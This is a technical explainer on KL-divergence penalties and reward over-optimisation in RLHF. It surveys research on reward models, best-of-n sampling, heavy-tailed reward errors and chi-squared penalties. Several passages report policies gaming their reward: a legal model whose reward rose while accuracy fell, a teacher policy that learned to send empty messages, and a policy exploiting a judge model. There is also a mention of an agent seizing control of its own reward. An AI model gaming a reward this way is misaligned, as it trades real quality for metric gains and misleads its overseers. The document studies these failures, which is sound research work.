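The penalty coefficient β rises when the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is above a target and falls when it is below. One update changes β by at most 2 per cent, so doubling or halving it takes at least about 35 updates. The targets were 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive text, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms. The machine-learning library PyTorch implements the same idea as *AdaptiveKLController*.

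In the running example, a target of 0.5 nats leads to β = 2 and the best policy. If the reward were 4s instead of 2s, the controller would raise β to 4 and the policy would stay at m = 1. The controller thus turns the penalty back into a limit on distance. But it receives no information about the true gain, so it would behave identically if the true curve were 2s − 0.5s² or 2s − 2s², for which the best targets would be 2 and 0.125 nats.

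An engineering trust region would use the actual improvement to make this adjustment. Ziegler and colleagues collected comparable information by having labellers regularly compare answers from the current policy with answers from the reference model, but they used it to track progress and retrain the reward model, not to adjust β. Retraining on fresh answers improved summaries. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries of news articles 65 per cent of the time over those produced using a reward model trained only on the reference model's answers. Retraining made no clear difference on the simpler style tasks.

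Too strong a KL penalty also hurts training. Jia and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with the ratio of reward difference to β set at 5,000, 2,000 or 200. At 200, where the relative penalty was strongest, the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

Other methods vary the strength of the KL penalty within a run. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each preference pair its own β and report better results than ordinary DPO on chatbot benchmarks. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) reduces the penalty on tokens where the reference model is uncertain, so that the policy can explore more there, and this did better than the standard penalty in experiments on addition. But the reference model's certainty about the next token does not show whether the reward model would score an unusual answer correctly.

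Early stopping sets the distance by ending the run after a chosen number of updates or at a chosen divergence. In the running example, stopping at 0.5 nats gives the same policy as β = 2 if training only shifts the mean. A real run may gain less reward for the same divergence. Ziegler and colleagues calculated the highest possible reward at each divergence in a test with a known reward function. After two million answers, their policies' rewards were clearly below this maximum, though longer training closed most of the gap. Two runs that stop at the same divergence can therefore differ in both reward and true quality.

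A team can also periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which removes the penalty for the distance already covered. If every round reaches its ideal policy, k rounds multiply the original probabilities by e^(kr/β), the same result as a single run with a penalty coefficient of β/k. With β = 8 in the running example, each round moves the mean by 0.25. Four rounds reach the best policy and eight lose the whole gain, although the KL divergence from each round's reference is only about 0.03 nats. Moving the reference is safer if people first check the new policy's answers and the team retrains the reward model on them, much as an engineer simulates a design before centring the next trust region on it.

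### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the language model. For each prompt, it samples n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score from the reward model. The number n takes the place of β, since a larger n gives the reward model more influence.

The KL divergence from the reference model follows from a short calculation. Suppose no two answers tie, and let F be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. For that answer to win, the other n − 1 must all score lower, so its probability is nF^(n−1) times its reference probability. Its log-ratio is therefore ln n + (n − 1) ln F. Among winning answers, ln F averages −1/n, which gives a divergence of

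ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is an upper bound when there are ties. It gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. No answer can become more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model. A KL penalty does not guarantee this, because it limits only the average log-ratio.

In the running example, the winner of 16 answers has an average s of 1.77 and a predicted gain of 3.5. A policy trained with a KL penalty to the same divergence has an average s of 1.92 and a predicted gain of 3.8. But the true gain is 1.1 for best-of-16 and only 0.16 for the trained policy, partly because winning answers vary less than the reference model's, so fewer of them lie far out where quality is worst. With n = 100, the average s rises to 2.5 and the true gain falls to about −0.5. Without ties, the divergence depends only on n, so it is 1.8 nats for best-of-16 whether the reward model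 is accurate or useless.

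## What happens to true quality as the KL budget grows

A policy's KL divergence from the reference model measures how far it has moved, but not whether its answers are better. Finding the best distance means judging answers at many distances, which would take very many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the true objective. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

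### The rise and fall of the gold score

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and a tenth of these formed the test set. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy already trained on human examples. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that this starting policy's average score was zero.

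As optimisation continued, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score using d, the square root of the KL divergence in nats, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score was close to

d(a − bd),

and for reinforcement learning it was close to

d(a − b ln d).

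The coefficients a and b are positive numbers fitted to the results, and b is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by comparing how well several candidates fit, not by deriving them. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The best-of-n curve has the same form as the running example, where the true gain is s(2 − s). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With a = 2 and b = 1, the peak is at 1, as in the running example.

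The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The location of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20, but raises the gain there only from 1.36 to 1.79. A small error in b could therefore lead a team to choose a budget far from the best one. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small moves, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

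### What changes the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller b under both methods, so over-optimisation set in later. The coefficients changed roughly logarithmically with parameter count, except that a stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to the two kinds of error described at the start. Selection noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the reward model predicts, which lowers a. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would lag behind the prediction but never fall. They therefore attribute most of the fall in the gold score, and so most of b, to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

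More preference data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but its effect on a and b followed no simple pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas training once on four times as many improved it substantially.

Policy size mattered less. When Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less.

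Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to raise the gold score, and it also reached a far higher divergence before the score began to fall. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each update builds on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Some of that divergence can come from changes in wording that affect neither the gold score nor the reward model's score. A KL budget that works for one method may therefore be wrong for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

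### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference model, but its gold score there was no better than an unpenalised policy's at the same KL divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early.

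The KL penalty raised the smaller reward model's score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between predicted and true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO's clipping slowed the policy's movement in every run, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat restrained.

If the result holds generally, a team can choose between a penalty and early stopping for convenience, but it still has to know where to stop. Collecting new labels during training can move the stopping point further out. Suppose a team trains a new reward model for each of k rounds and moves the policy a distance d/k in each. Adding up the gains gives

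d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

Four rounds therefore add about 1.39bd to the gain from covering the same distance in one round. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to the total distance. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the formula fails for very small moves. New rounds also don't correct the part of the error that lowers a.

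### What a gold model can miss

The gold model is itself a surrogate for human judgement, and in one published example it gives a higher score to the answer that a person would probably like less. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model ranked ten sampled answers, the top one was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. When it ranked 30,000, the top one described a pothole as a weakness in a road surface and had a gold score of 0.55.

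*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports a later experiment of the same kind, in which the gold model, with 8 billion parameters, matched 75.2 per cent of held-out preference labels. Human labels are noisy, so no model could match all of them, but some of the disagreement may be the gold model's error. If the gold model and the smaller model share an error, exploiting it raises both scores and looks like a real improvement. Quality as judged by people could therefore start to fall before the gold score does.

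Gao and colleagues also used noise-free labels, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They found similar curves in a question-answering setting but did not test the formulas on human judgements.

### How much KL divergence the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose the rule for data that Gao and colleagues had not found. They model the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that the expected gain in true quality is at most

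σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The budget limits the gain because a policy that uses no information about quality has an average gain of zero, and moving K nats away from it can add at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). In the running example, the reward 2s has a standard deviation of 2, so the limit at 0.5 nats is 2, which equals the tuned policy's predicted gain.

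The data limit the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels carry no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, and the best of N normal draws grows only with the square root of ln N.

Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), a larger budget does not raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats. Increasing the budget more slowly misses achievable quality, while increasing it faster risks over-optimisation. If every answer were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the useful budget from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, but the maximum gain by only 37 per cent.

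They tested the predicted effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each size, they compared ten reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also reweighted the same answers by e^(r/β) to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

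For the smallest reward model under best-of-n, a curve based on √(ln M) fitted the peak gold score with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for ln M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. These results rule out rapid growth in the peak score with more data but hardly distinguish the two logarithmic curves. With the two larger reward models and noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M). Growth remained slow when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

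These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the recommended budget rests mainly on the theory. The theoretical limit also levels off instead of falling, so it does not predict how much quality an excessive budget would lose. Aouad and colleagues did not train policies. They enlarged each dataset by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, and collecting more comparisons for the same prompts might produce a different trend.

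### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, but their policies can still over-optimise. The log-ratios that DPO uses as scores can be wrong about unfamiliar answers, just as a reward model can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's answers to the human answers in the dataset. The formula d(a − b ln d) fitted these win rates with about half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length, one possible source of error, changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation.

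A softer version of best-of-n sampling relies less on the reward model without sampling fewer answers. It picks one of the n answers at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that always taking the top answer is preferable when the reward model is exact. When the reward model has errors, the paper's bounds favour an intermediate preference for high scores at each n. Choosing the strength of that preference requires some knowledge of the errors, as choosing β does.

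### The usable budget varies between models

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found that a similar KL divergence could be harmless for one model and damaging for another. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarise online posts. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output without comparing it with a reference model.

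At a low learning rate, the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably while their KL divergence grew steadily. But the model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at similar divergences. It failed to beat its starting point with any of six bonus strengths, even at half the original learning rate. With a KL penalty, it trained stably at a learning rate ten times as high.

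To limit each update to the 2.8-billion model, Çağatan and Akgün reduced PPO's clipping range to 0.0001 (0.2 is typical), but the size of the updates, measured by KL divergence, still grew during training and the model eventually over-optimised. They attribute this to the entropy bonus, which increases as the policy's answers become less probable. A KL penalty instead grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls the policy back. When they reversed the sign of the bonus, the 1-billion model no longer over-optimised at the higher learning rate, but no strength they tried produced a stable improvement in the 2.8-billion model.

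The odd result for the middle size may be partly chance, because Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once. The reward models may also have differed. In the pipeline Çağatan and Akgün describe, the reward model starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, so its errors could change with the policy's size. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they found almost the same best divergence for two policies.

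KL budgets can also be hard to compare because teams may record the divergence differently. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The recorded KL divergence was only 0.007 at that point. The training method, GRPO, averages the divergence over the tokens in an answer. If the recorded value was also a per-token average, the total over a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats, which is not a small shift.

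By the end of training, the model's answers to 141 of 320 held-out questions had gone from right to wrong, and 4 had gone from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A limit of 0.01 on the recorded divergence would not have prevented the early loss of accuracy, although the same limit might be safe for another model and reward.

### Quality left unused

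Too much caution can reduce true quality more than over-optimisation does. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared two ways of allowing for errors in the reward model. One maximises expected reward under the least favourable errors of a given total size. The other minimises regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the same errors.

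Suppose two answers have scores of 1 and 0, and the errors in those scores can total up to 2. Expected reward falls most when the error lowers the score of the answer the policy gives more often. Maximising worst-case expected reward therefore means giving each answer half the time, ignoring their ranking. Minimising worst-case regret means giving the higher-scoring answer 75 per cent of the time. The worst-case regret is 0.75, compared with 1.5 for an even split and 1 for always giving the higher-scoring answer.

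In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the first, pessimistic method reached a peak gold score of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO, 1.27 for GRPO and 1.43 for the regret method. These are the highest scores during training, and stopping each run at its peak would require the gold scores. A very cautious method might compare better if the runs continued well past their peaks. But PPO's best policy scored much higher than the pessimistic method's best, so the pessimism prevented real improvements as well as false ones.

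### Removing the penalty when a rule checks the answers

In 2025, several teams that trained models to reason about mathematics dropped the KL penalty. Their reward came from a rule that checked the final answer, not from a model of human preferences. An influential example is *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Its developers rewrote the problems so that every answer was an integer, to make the checks reliable.

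"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" argues that a penalty for moving away from the starting model is unnecessary, because a model has to move far from it to learn to write long chains of reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary GRPO. But the paper reports scores as five other changes were added one at a time, and does not compare training with and without the penalty, so the improvement is not evidence that removing the penalty helped.

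One of those changes, raising the upper clipping range from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, suggests that a limit on individual updates was too tight. At 0.2, training stops pushing up a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 can rise freely. The higher range kept the answers more varied and added 2 points to the AIME score.

*UloRL* (2025) also removed the penalty, following DAPO. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) tested a smaller model with and without the penalty under three versions of the reward and found little difference, which agrees with the small effect Jia and colleagues found. The penalty seems to matter little for accuracy in many of these runs.

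With a more reliable reward, the policy can move further before the over-prediction outweighs the real gain. If the reward is exact, the distance needs no limit. In the running example, halving the over-prediction at every distance raises the best budget from 0.5 to 2 nats and doubles the true gain.

The C√L term in the bound from Tang and colleagues gives a more cautious rule. If the reward model's typical error √L halves, the factor C, which grows with distance, can double without increasing the term. In the running example, this allows only 0.7 more nats. The rule is more cautious because the bound must hold for any pattern of errors, including some that grow much faster than those in the example.

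### The costs of removing it

A rule that checks the final answer can measure correctness exactly without measuring anything else the model does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, many policies earn the maximum reward, and only the KL penalty favours one that resembles the original model.

Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 30 per cent of the time, another 10 per cent, and a wrong answer otherwise. With a very small KL penalty, the best policy gives the correct answers in the same three-to-one ratio and almost never gives the wrong one. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the rarer correct answer scores just as well.

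The example also shows that a policy can reach perfect accuracy without moving far from the reference model. If the reference model is right with probability q, the nearest policy that is always right has a divergence of ln(1/q) from it. That is 0.9 nats in the example and 6.9 nats for a problem the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts. A real model may move further because it uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to solve one problem can change its answers to others.

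In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way lose the ability to solve some problems they had solved before, even while average accuracy rises or holds steady. GRPO's reward provides no signal when every sampled answer to a prompt is correct, so updates for other prompts can erode the model's ability to solve it. They reduced the forgetting by making retention an explicit part of training, so their result does not show how much a KL penalty would have helped.

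*APO* (2025) compares training with and without the KL penalty for a model that reasons about images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on mathematical reasoning at first, but its performance later declined. With the penalty, it improved more slowly but steadily, and it did consistently better on general tests.

A fixed penalty can also hold back long runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty because it made training more stable and the answers more varied, but found that the penalty increasingly dominated the objective and shrank the updates. To fix this, it periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the same stall after a few hundred steps.

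Removing the penalty is riskier when another language model judges the answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with a judge that could see the correct answers (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The policy still learned to exploit the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed. Even rule-based rewards left some room for exploitation, because they usually include points for format, which a policy can pursue instead of solving the problem.

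Their alternative to the KL penalty discourages the policy from settling where a small change in its weights would sharply change the reward. It prevented the collapse with the judge and outperformed a KL penalty in their other experiments. The theory behind it assumes that true quality changes gradually, so a sharp peak in the reward is probably an error. Like the smoothing in RoMA, it does not protect against errors that build up gradually, as they do in the running example.

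## When small KL divergence does not keep out large errors

A KL penalty is proportional to the average log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, regardless of how wrong the reward model is. The divergence can therefore stay small while the policy shifts a little probability onto rare answers that the reward model scores far too high.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million times and the policy gives it once in a hundred. The log-ratio for these answers is ln 10,000, or 9.2, but they have a weight of only 1 per cent in the average, so they add about 0.09 nats to the divergence. The other answers become slightly less likely, which lowers the total to about 0.08 nats, a sixth of the best budget in the running example. If the reward model overestimates the rare answers by 10,000, the policy's average score rises by about 100 without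 any improvement in quality.

The divergence rises only slightly if the answers are rarer under the reference model. Raising their probability to 1 per cent uses 0.08 nats if the reference model gives them once in a million times, and 0.15 nats if it gives them once in a billion. With a limit of 10 nats, one of the targets Ziegler and colleagues used, a policy could give the one-in-a-million answers 76 per cent of the time. As with density in offline design, an answer's probability under the reference model does not show whether its score is accurate.

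The chi-squared divergence grows much faster in such cases because it uses the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) instead of its logarithm. It is the average of that ratio over the policy's answers, minus 1, which is about 100 for the one-in-a-million answers and about 100,000 for the one-in-a-billion answers.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this problem can arise whenever the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. With heavy-tailed rewards, for any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy's average quality is close to the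 reference model's, so nearly all of its extra reward is error.

The proof moves a small probability, c/t, onto answers with rewards above t, which raises the average reward by about c or more. As t grows, the policy gives these answers less often, which lowers the KL divergence, but they also become rarer under the reference model, which raises it. The tail of the distribution determines which effect is larger.

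For example, suppose c = 1 and the probability of an error above t is either 1/t³, a power law, or e^(−t), an exponential.

| Threshold, t | Policy's probability of an error above t | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

In every row, the average error rises by about 1.5 under the power law and by 1 under the exponential. Under the power law, the policy can produce this rise with arbitrarily little divergence. It can even produce a rise of 150 with only 0.003 nats, if one in 10,000 of its answers has an error above a million. Under the exponential, the divergence approaches 1 nat rather than zero.

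A bound that Wang and colleagues use makes the same distinction. For any positive λ, the average error under the policy is at most

(KL + ln E_ref[e^(λ × error)])/λ,

where E_ref is the average over the reference model's answers. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, this reduces to σ√(2 KL), the same form as the earlier limit on gains in quality. If they are heavy-tailed, the expectation is infinite for every λ and the bound is useless. In the one-in-a-million example, the errors have a standard deviation of 10. Normal errors with the same standard deviation could add at most 4 to the average score at 0.08 nats, instead of 100.

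The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. Its normalising constant, Z, is infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum for any β.

For light-tailed errors, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β towards zero raises the ideal policy's true quality without limit, provided the errors are independent of true quality and quality has no upper limit. They find a similar contrast for a method that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, raising the threshold eventually brings no improvement over the reference model if errors are heavy-tailed, but unlimited improvement if they are light-tailed and independent of true quality.

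Independence between error and true quality is a strong assumption. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from average quality. For the rest, its errors are normally distributed with twice the standard deviation of quality. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at each level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to answers near average quality with large errors, so selecting for higher scores cannot raise average quality much more than one standard deviation above the mean.

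They tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion, to find out which case is more realistic. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and 16,000 texts would probably not include a one-in-a-million answer.

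Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The chat model was extremely unlikely to write the highest-scoring sequence they found, with a log-probability of about −1,340. Changing the model to write that sequence 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is far from the catastrophic case, although a stronger search might find a sequence that raises the reward more for the same divergence.

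If these models are typical, heavy tails do not explain the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that errors depend on quality, because answers with inflated scores may have features that people dislike. They acknowledge other explanations, including heavier tails in the reward models Gao and colleagues used.

Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out the extreme case, but it can introduce a new error when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would lose the incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping also does not prevent a policy from exploiting moderate errors. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can still learn to always give an answer that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats.

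### Staying close to an imitation of people

The reference model learns to predict what people write, but it is only an approximation and gives some probability to things they would never write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can exploit that probability while staying close to the reference model.

Suppose the human demonstrators never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1 per cent because there was not enough training data to rule it out. The KL divergence from the demonstrators to the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is good by the usual measure. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrators, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

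Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrators and gives shorter programs more prior weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. The theorem also requires an event that has never happened before and has a short description.

1. Take any model of the demonstrators that fits the data so far.
2. Write a second model that behaves identically until the new event happens, then searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it.
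3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which covers descriptions of the event, the reward function and the target reward, plus a small constant.
4. The two models have made identical predictions so far, so the data cannot separate them. The second model therefore keeps about 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

Once the event happens, a policy can follow the high-reward behaviour with a divergence from the imitator of roughly Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe (Δ = 20), the divergence is about 14 nats. This is the total over the agent's whole remaining lifetime, because after the switch the imitator assigns high probability to the new behaviour continuing.

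More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No one can run this ideal imitator, and a real language model may not favour short programs as it does. The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy exists near the imitator. That policy is a danger only if the agent is capable enough to find it and nearly maximal reward requires bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue for the second condition using the example of an agent that takes control of its own reward, but they treat the condition as an assumption.

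Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that rating as its reward. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the policy was built so that its divergence from it over a whole 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. They had first tried an ordinary penalty, but it was either too weak to restrain the policy once it found a high reward or so strong that the policy learned nothing.

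With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, because after those Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence. With a budget of 10 nats, the policy went silent only part of the time. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated unmodified Mixtral's teacher above the 20-nat policy 89 per cent of the time and above the 10-nat policy 85 per cent of the time.

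Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who kept answering with silence, so they infer that the policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. They did not measure how often human teachers do this. The experiment also used a deliberately crude reward, and high reward was not what made the silence simple, so the experiment does not test the claim that high-reward policies tend to be simple.

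With the same total KL budget, longer conversations had a lower divergence per token, but their proportion of empty teacher turns was about the same as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and higher at 20. This is another reason to limit the divergence over the whole output rather than the average per token.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it. Suppose one plausible model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator gives them 0.6 and 0.1, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true model of the demonstrators is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than they would, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator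 is also within that budget of the demonstrators.

This method needs a threshold for how plausible a model has to be. Setting it too high may exclude the true model and void the guarantee, while setting it too low admits so many models that their predictions rarely agree, and the agent keeps asking for help. In theory, these requests become rare over time, but nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on this where a failure could be catastrophic.

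### Why a KL penalty often works anyway

These results show that harmful policies exist within a small KL divergence of the reference model, but training may not reach them. Two million answers sampled from the reference model would contain about two of the one-in-a-million kind, and an answer with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly not appear. Training can still find such answers if intermediate steps also raise the reward, as they did for the silent teacher, but no such steps lead to a large error at an isolated answer.

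Kwa and colleagues also point out that the policy in their theorem, with a tiny divergence and a huge reward, is only one of many that score well. Under an ordinary penalty, they think it more likely that the divergence and the reward will both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are less optimistic about a fixed limit or a controller that aims for a target divergence, because under a limit, making the errors more extreme may raise the reward more than improving quality does. Their argument is informal and assumes a simple model of training.

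Ordinary training can also reach a large divergence without harm. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gold score under PPO peaked at about 27 nats. The same divergence would allow a policy to always give an answer that the reference model gives once in 500 billion times. Since far worse behaviour was possible while PPO was still improving, the size of the divergence alone cannot explain the lack of harm. Milder errors, limited search and stopping before the decline are more plausible explanations, but all of them could change with a more capable optimiser or a different reward.

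### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty heavily penalises answers that are rare under the reference model, even when the policy seldom gives them. In the running example, where the policy's answers have mean m, the chi-squared divergence from the reference model is e^(m²) − 1.

| Mean of tuned policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
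| 2 | 2 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,102 | −3 |

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) connects this to the amount of preference data. It defines a policy's coverage coefficient as the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own answers, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. If the preference data come from the reference model, a high coefficient means that they contain few examples of what the policy does. A policy has a coefficient of about 101 if 1 per cent of its answers are ones that the reference model gives one time in a million.

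A good pessimistic method needs enough comparisons to cover the policy it is measured against. A method without pessimism may need enough to cover every policy it could choose, because it may choose one whose score is overestimated. According to Huang and colleagues, ordinary KL-penalised training may need this wider coverage, so over-optimisation is partly a failure to use the available data well. Their method has a guarantee that requires only the narrower coverage when a single score explains people's preferences, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. They prove that no method can have this guarantee for preferences in general.

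The method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Let z be an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO treats β log z as the answer's score, while χPO uses β(z + log z), which combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. The change makes little difference for common answers, because their z cannot be large, but it makes z for rare answers grow roughly in proportion to the score instead of exponentially.

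For example, suppose β = 0.05 and the reference policy gives a certain answer one time in a million, but that answer scores 1 higher than every other. The ideal policy under a KL penalty gives it 99.8 per cent of the time. Under the combined penalty, z is only about 18, so the ideal policy gives it about 18 times in a million.

The same restriction applies if the rare answer really is better. To let the policy give it even 1 per cent of the time, the team would have to lower β to about 0.0001. A penalty strict enough to exclude rare errors can also prevent a model from learning to solve hard problems. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the nearest policy that always solves it has a KL divergence from the reference of 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999.

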